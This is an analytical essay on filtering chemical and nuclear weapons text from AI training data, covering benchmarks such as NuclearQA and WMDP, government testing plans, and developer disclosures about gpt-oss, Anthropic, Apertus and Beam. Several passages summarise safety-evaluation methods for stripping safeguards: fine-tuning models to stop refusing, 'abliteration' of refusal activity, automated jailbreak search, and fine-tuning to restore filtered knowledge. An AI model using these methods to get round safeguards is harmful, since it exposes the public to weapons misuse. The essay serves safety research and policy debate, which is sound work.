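NuclearQA, a set of 100 questions written by nuclear specialists, tests civil knowledge. It can't show whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge, but it could help measure the collateral loss of harmless knowledge. Acharya and colleagues divided the questions roughly evenly into easy, medium and hard. Three quarters need only a short answer, and the rest are open-ended. Specialists grade the answers from 1, for nonsense, to 5, for a correct answer, because automatic scoring worked poorly on the subject. Partial text matching, for example, would give "H" half credit as the symbol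 for helium, although H is the symbol for hydrogen.

In 2023, Llama 2 did best of the four models tested, answering 27 of the 100 questions fully correctly. Today's models would presumably do far better. To measure the effect of filtering, a developer would need to run the questions on both a filtered and an unfiltered version of a model. The test has only 100 questions, so if the two versions disagreed on a fifth of them, it would reliably detect only a drop of about 12.5 points or more. Filtering would most probably damage knowledge of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and general questions about atoms and radiation are unlikely to reveal that damage. A developer would need several hundred questions on those plants, reactor safety and radiation protection.

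A broad exam is no substitute for a subject-specific one. Li and colleagues also used their unlearning method to remove physics from Zephyr-7B. Its score on MMLU's physics questions fell from 38.8% to 22.2%, which is below chance, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.6% to 56.6%. A developer that looked only at the overall score could miss the loss of physics knowledge. Checking mathematics, the subject closest to physics in their test, would not have revealed the loss either, because college and high school mathematics scores barely changed.

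### Why nuclear weapons lack a WMDP

Secrecy law stops cleared experts from writing a public nuclear version of WMDP for the same reason it stops them from labelling documents for a filter. An answer key would confirm which of four statements is true, and questions chosen to lie near the limit of what is classified would show readers where that limit is. People without clearance could write the questions, but nobody who knew the answers could correct them.

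A radiological benchmark would face fewer legal obstacles, but it would have little to measure because there is little radiological text that a filter should remove.

The government can write the nuclear questions that companies can't. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, in October 2024 President Biden gave the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) 120 days to develop a capability for "rapid systematic testing" of whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The NNSA was to work with the National Security Agency and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models. The R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* adds that the plan included classified and unclassified testing, attempts to provoke dangerous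 answers, and secure ways for companies to hand over their models.

The American Institute of Physics reported in its policy newsletter that, under the plan, the AI Safety Institute would run voluntary, unclassified tests for chemical weapons risks, while the Department of Energy would test for nuclear risks and report to the president each year. The department had already agreed to work with the Commerce Department on testing advanced models (*DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding*, 2024). The department also joined a task force, chaired by the AI Safety Institute, whose subjects included radiological and nuclear security.

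The 120 days ran out in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office. In June 2026 he replaced Biden's memorandum, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls outdated and burdensome. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) dates the replacement to 5 June, three days after Trump set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cybersecurity abilities of advanced models. The new memorandum also calls for standard tests, but these are for AI systems that the government uses for national security, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

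Biden's instruction to the NNSA has therefore lapsed, but the agency may still be testing models. It evidently didn't need the memorandum, because it had begun testing Claude six months earlier. It is unclear whether the agency met the 120-day deadline or which companies' models it has tested since.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with enough computing power can run WMDP-Chem on an open-weight model, fine-tune the model on ordinary chemistry papers and run the test again to see how quickly the knowledge returns. The developer can't stop them or choose the questions. But they can't tell how much the filter removed unless the developer also releases an unfiltered version, which would defeat the purpose of filtering if the model were powerful.

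Outsiders can check only half of a developer's claim about filtering out nuclear weapons content. They can measure whether the filtered model still understands reactors and radiation, but usually not whether it lacks weapons knowledge. A researcher who pressed the model for weapons details would usually be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, and notes recording a correct answer might be Restricted Data.

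The government could narrow the gap by copying Li and colleagues' check on biology. Researchers without access to classified information could write a public test on civil nuclear engineering, and the NNSA could give the same models both that test and a classified one. If scores on the two tests were correlated, the agency could say so without publishing any classified questions, and developers could then use the public test to judge their filters. Outsiders would have to trust the agency's statement, and its classification officers might object even to that, though they would probably approve it more readily than an answer key.

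## What developers report about filtering chemical and nuclear text

Outsiders can check little about filters, so they mostly depend on what developers disclose. OpenAI has confirmed that it filters CBRN text, but says little about how well this works outside biology. An Anthropic employee has explained why the company decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. A researcher who helped develop the method wants to see the evidence.

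### OpenAI's reused filter

OpenAI trained its open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A later passage describes the removed material only as "certain harmful data" related to CBRN weapons. Neither passage gives the amount of text removed or the effect of the filtering on any subject.

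OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) briefly describes the original filters. The company used its Moderation API, which flags text that breaks its content rules, and other classifiers to find CBRN text, hateful content, violence and child sexual abuse material in the data. OpenAI called this an additional layer of defence. It found that most effective safety work happens after pretraining, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. This limitation applies particularly to chemistry.

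Reusing the filters saved work, but GPT-4o and gpt-oss arguably need different thresholds. OpenAI ran GPT-4o on its own computers, so it could block dangerous answers if the filter missed something. It can't do that for gpt-oss, so a lower threshold, which removes more text, would make sense for that model.

OpenAI went further with biology, cutting several biology-related datasets roughly in half (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). To see whether this mattered, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data hadn't had the same cut. They trained both models to stop refusing and then tested them on biology. Gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, and they concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins".

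This is weak evidence against filters, because the comparison tested halving whole datasets. o4-mini's data probably went through the CBRN filters too, in which case the comparison can't show their effect. Earlier research linked a model's recall of a fact to the logarithm of the fact's frequency. If recall were simply proportional to that logarithm, cutting a fact from 1,000 documents to 500 would reduce recall by a tenth, while cutting one from four documents to two would reduce it by half. Halving the chemistry data should therefore have little effect on recall of textbook chemistry. It might reduce recall of rare weapons text more, but it would also reduce recall of rare, useful facts.

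The published tests do not cover the chemical part of the filter. OpenAI lists five tests under the heading "Biological and Chemical", and all five are about biology. Wallace and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, included WMDP's chemistry questions and other questions on organic reactions and molecules in the training, and then tested it on biology. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" level of biological and chemical capability, but the published results don't show how much chemistry it knew. The method's three outside reviewers were METR, which evaluates AI models, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist.

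### Anthropic's reasons for looking elsewhere

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company hadn't adopted filtering as its protection against chemical and biological weapons. He began with filtering's main advantage, which is that jailbreaks and stolen weights matter much less if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

Removing only text directly related to these weapons had fairly small effects on the model's abilities. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that models became much less useful to scientists. He wasn't sure the reduction in risk would justify the loss. He also expected filtering to work less well as models do more of their own research with search tools. Anthropic had tried to filter that material too, but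 the filtering still didn't provide enough assurance.

The company prefers its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with the model. Wei considers them strong, adaptable to different threats, and easy to update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

Wei's account sounds more pessimistic than Anthropic's experiment of August 2025, in which a filter cut the model's above-chance score on hazardous knowledge by a third without measurable harm to its other abilities. Both could be right, because a strong model might still be able to help an attacker after losing a third of its hazardous knowledge, and Anthropic may have used harder tests than multiple-choice questions. It is hard to tell because Wei gave no model sizes, test names or scores.

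A commenter in the discussion that followed claimed that Anthropic had already filtered some CBRN text from the training data for Claude Opus 4 to keep the model below the threshold for stricter safeguards. According to the commenter, the model didn't end up clearly below it. Anthropic did release Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards in May 2025, but it might have done so even if it had filtered nothing. The commenter gave no source, so the claim is best treated as a rumour.

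Wei's finding about narrow filtering probably applies at least as strongly to chemistry, where a model can infer more of the removed material. His worry about the effect on harmless users probably does too, because chemistry has more of them.

Wei didn't discuss nuclear weapons, but he said he wouldn't rule out filtering in areas with little or no dual-use information. Nuclear weapon design fits that description better than anything in chemistry, but text on enrichment and reprocessing plants contains too much dual-use information to qualify.

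### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, who worked on the biology filtering experiments at EleutherAI, replied that he was glad Wei had shared this but nobody should change their mind about filtering without more evidence. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a multi-stage filter, and how much related knowledge the model had lost. He also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks written by experts, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

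His own group's models had fallen to near chance on WMDP's biology questions without a notable loss on ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues had also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own internal activity when a harmful subject comes up. Filtering did better on average against an automated attack that searches for text to defeat a model's safeguards. This supports the advantage Wei conceded, but circuit breaking works inside the model, while Anthropic's alternative is a classifier outside it.

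Publishing the details would be most useful for chemical weapons, because Wei's remarks may be the only public evidence about a serious attempt to filter chemical weapons text, and he reported it together with biology. Anthropic would probably need the government's agreement to publish anything precise about nuclear weapons.

Another commenter estimated that training a model with six billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, and that the cost rises in proportion to both numbers. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would cost about $2 million. A large company could afford this, but it is a lot for a university, and O'Brien said that a lack of computing power had delayed his colleagues' plans to study how filtering works in larger models.

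#### Replacing the removed text

O'Brien's main technical suggestion was to replace the removed documents with harmless ones from the same field. In his experiments, replacing the flagged documents with general biology text prevented most of the loss in harmless biology knowledge.

Developers can add plenty of harmless chemistry text to replace what a filter removes, but it may not contain the same knowledge. If a filter removed many reports on manufacturing pesticides, a developer could replace them with chemistry lectures and keep the model's exam scores, but the model would still be worse at making pesticides. Restoring that ability would require documents from the same branch of industrial chemistry, where a classifier might struggle to pick out the harmless ones.

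In nuclear engineering, there may not be enough text left after filtering to make up for what was removed. In the earlier example based on the Department of Energy's research database, a filter removed about 8,500 of some 11,500 abstracts on enrichment and reprocessing. To restore the original volume, a developer would have to repeat each of the remaining 3,000 almost four times. The model would learn those abstracts better but wouldn't recover anything that was only in the others. Text on running reactors would be easy to add, but safeguards inspectors need to know about enrichment and reprocessing plants.

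#### A second model for scientists

O'Brien also suggested producing two versions of a model trained on filtered text. Nearly everyone would use the filtered version, which he thought might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate. The developer would continue training a copy on the removed text and offer it only to registered scientists. Filtered models can learn a missing subject from enough text, which is a weakness when an attacker downloads the weights but makes the second version cheaper to produce.

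This method works best if the people who need the removed knowledge are few and easy to identify, as virologists are. Chemical weapons specialists at the OPCW or a defence laboratory would also be easy to register. It works less well if the filter removes a lot of ordinary industrial chemistry, because the developer would then have to vet chemical firms, farm advisers and teachers in many countries. A narrow filter would leave fewer people to vet, but Wei found that narrow filtering had small effects.

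To train a second model on nuclear weapons text, a developer would have to keep the text it filtered out, and both the text and the model could be sensitive. If officials classified the model, only people with clearances could use it, and the company would have to protect it as a secret. It would make more sense for a government laboratory to train such a model. A developer could offer fuel companies and inspectors a similar model for enrichment and reprocessing, subject to export rules on who may see unpublished technology.

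#### Search tools

Wei's point about search tools is hardest to answer in chemistry, because so much of the literature is public. O'Brien has moved closer to Wei's view. In autumn 2026 he wrote that filtering alone isn't enough to make open-weight models safe, since an attacker can fine-tune the model or put the missing text in the prompt, and that he worried his group had made the method look too good.

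He also reconsidered O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 argument that a model with a search tool adds little because a person could use the tool directly. He now thinks it applied to the chatbots of the time. He can write code himself, but AI agents that run his experiments still help him enormously. An agent that reads chemistry papers, compares them and diagnoses a failed reaction could help a chemist in a similar way.

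Search tools can't retrieve unpublished nuclear text, so this objection is weaker for weapon design. They can still collect scattered public fragments, and an agent that can write and run programs can also do some of the calculations.

One commenter argued that filtering is redundant when a model can find weapons text online. To prevent that, a developer must train the model not to look or monitor what it does, and either safeguard would also keep users from getting weapons knowledge the model already has. This seems mostly right for a model that the developer hosts, although filtering would still help if the other safeguards failed. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, because users can remove both safeguards. Filtering the training data of those models at least forces an attacker to find the text.

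### Where nuclear weapons rank

Large developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they track and the capability levels at which they must add safeguards. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it tracked biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement. Its April 2025 framework put nuclear and radiological risk among its "research categories", which it studies without the same commitments. The 2025 frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds for CBRN weapons as a group.

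A shared threshold doesn't rank the four kinds of weapon, but a model can reach it on biology alone. Safeguards may then cover nuclear conversations even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous on that subject. OpenAI's narrower category makes its priorities clearer, but the company therefore filters nuclear text without tracking nuclear capability, so nothing in its framework would prompt it to check whether that part of the filter works.

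Ranking nuclear weapons as a lower risk is reasonable because fissile material is hard to get. A developer that considers the risk low should either leave most nuclear text in the training data or measure what the model loses from filtering it.

### Apertus 1.5 and the home weapon maker

For their tests of the Swiss Apertus models, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, imagine a moderately sophisticated person who asks the model how to make a weapon at home. They therefore leave out biological weapons, because these need specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons, because it is hard to get the parts, assemble them and prepare the weapon for delivery. They accept that tests for both are important for the most advanced models, but don't consider them a main concern for a medium-sized one. Apertus 1.5 comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

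Anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so the researchers did this before testing. They used abliteration, which finds and suppresses the pattern of internal activity linked to refusing. They then questioned the altered and unaltered models in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

The altered models gave realistic-looking recipes. None of those examined contained enough information to make a weapon at home from the recipe alone, and none went beyond what is on the web. Xu and colleagues attributed this to "concept collapse", which seems to mean that the model confuses related ideas. They judged the models safe to release.

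Leaving out nuclear weapons makes sense for this attacker, who has no fissile material. That reasoning doesn't apply to a state programme, but Apertus would probably be little help to one anyway. The decision on biology is more questionable, because OpenAI and Reflection AI both take seriously the idea that a model could help novices make a biological weapon. For chemical weapons, asking whether a recipe is sufficient alone is a lenient test of the model, since a real attacker could correct a faulty recipe using other sources or by asking the model again. The comparison with the web partly offsets this.

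Xu and colleagues describe limited capability, rather than training to refuse, as the main defence against malicious use. This defence weakens as the project improves its models. The models' WMDP scores rose by about two points between versions 1.0 and 1.5, in line with general ability, and the researchers chose not to try to lower them because the test overlaps so much with useful knowledge. Filtering could in principle keep weapons knowledge low while general ability rises. Apertus would be well suited to testing this for chemistry, because its training data is public and other researchers have already searched much of it for chemical terms.

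The project also gave early access to Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its specialists can tell whether a chemical recipe would work, which most AI researchers can't. The report includes the project's own results but not the laboratory's. The project keeps its test criteria private because they could help an attacker, and offers its full review on request.

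### Beam's postponed filters

Reflection AI trained Beam, an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens. It removed duplicate and near-duplicate text, sexual content and various kinds of personal data. The list doesn't mention weapons, and Reflection AI writes that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". Its public account therefore gives no reason to think it filtered out chemical or nuclear weapons text.

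Removing duplicates may have accidentally acted as a weak filter. When many websites have reposted a weapons manual, keeping only one copy reduces how well the model learns it. Removing duplicates does nothing about facts that many documents, such as textbooks, state in different words.

Beam's main protection is its training to refuse. On a biology benchmark, it refused 64.6% of high-risk requests, more than all but one of the 13 models tested, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Those are good results for a model used as released, but someone can train the refusals away.

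Reflection AI assesses biological and chemical weapons as separate risks and has no nuclear category. It rates Beam's effect on both as "Limited", meaning the model doesn't materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. OpenAI made a similar comparison for biology before releasing gpt-oss. The reasoning is sound for a single release, because filtering Beam would achieve little if an attacker could download an equally capable unfiltered model.

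Rating a model's risk relative to its competitors gives developers little reason to filter. A model trained on chemical weapons text gets the same rating as a filtered one if competing models are equally capable in that area, and each more capable release raises the level that the next developer can match. If several developers adopted a filter together, they would avoid part of this problem, though older models would remain available.
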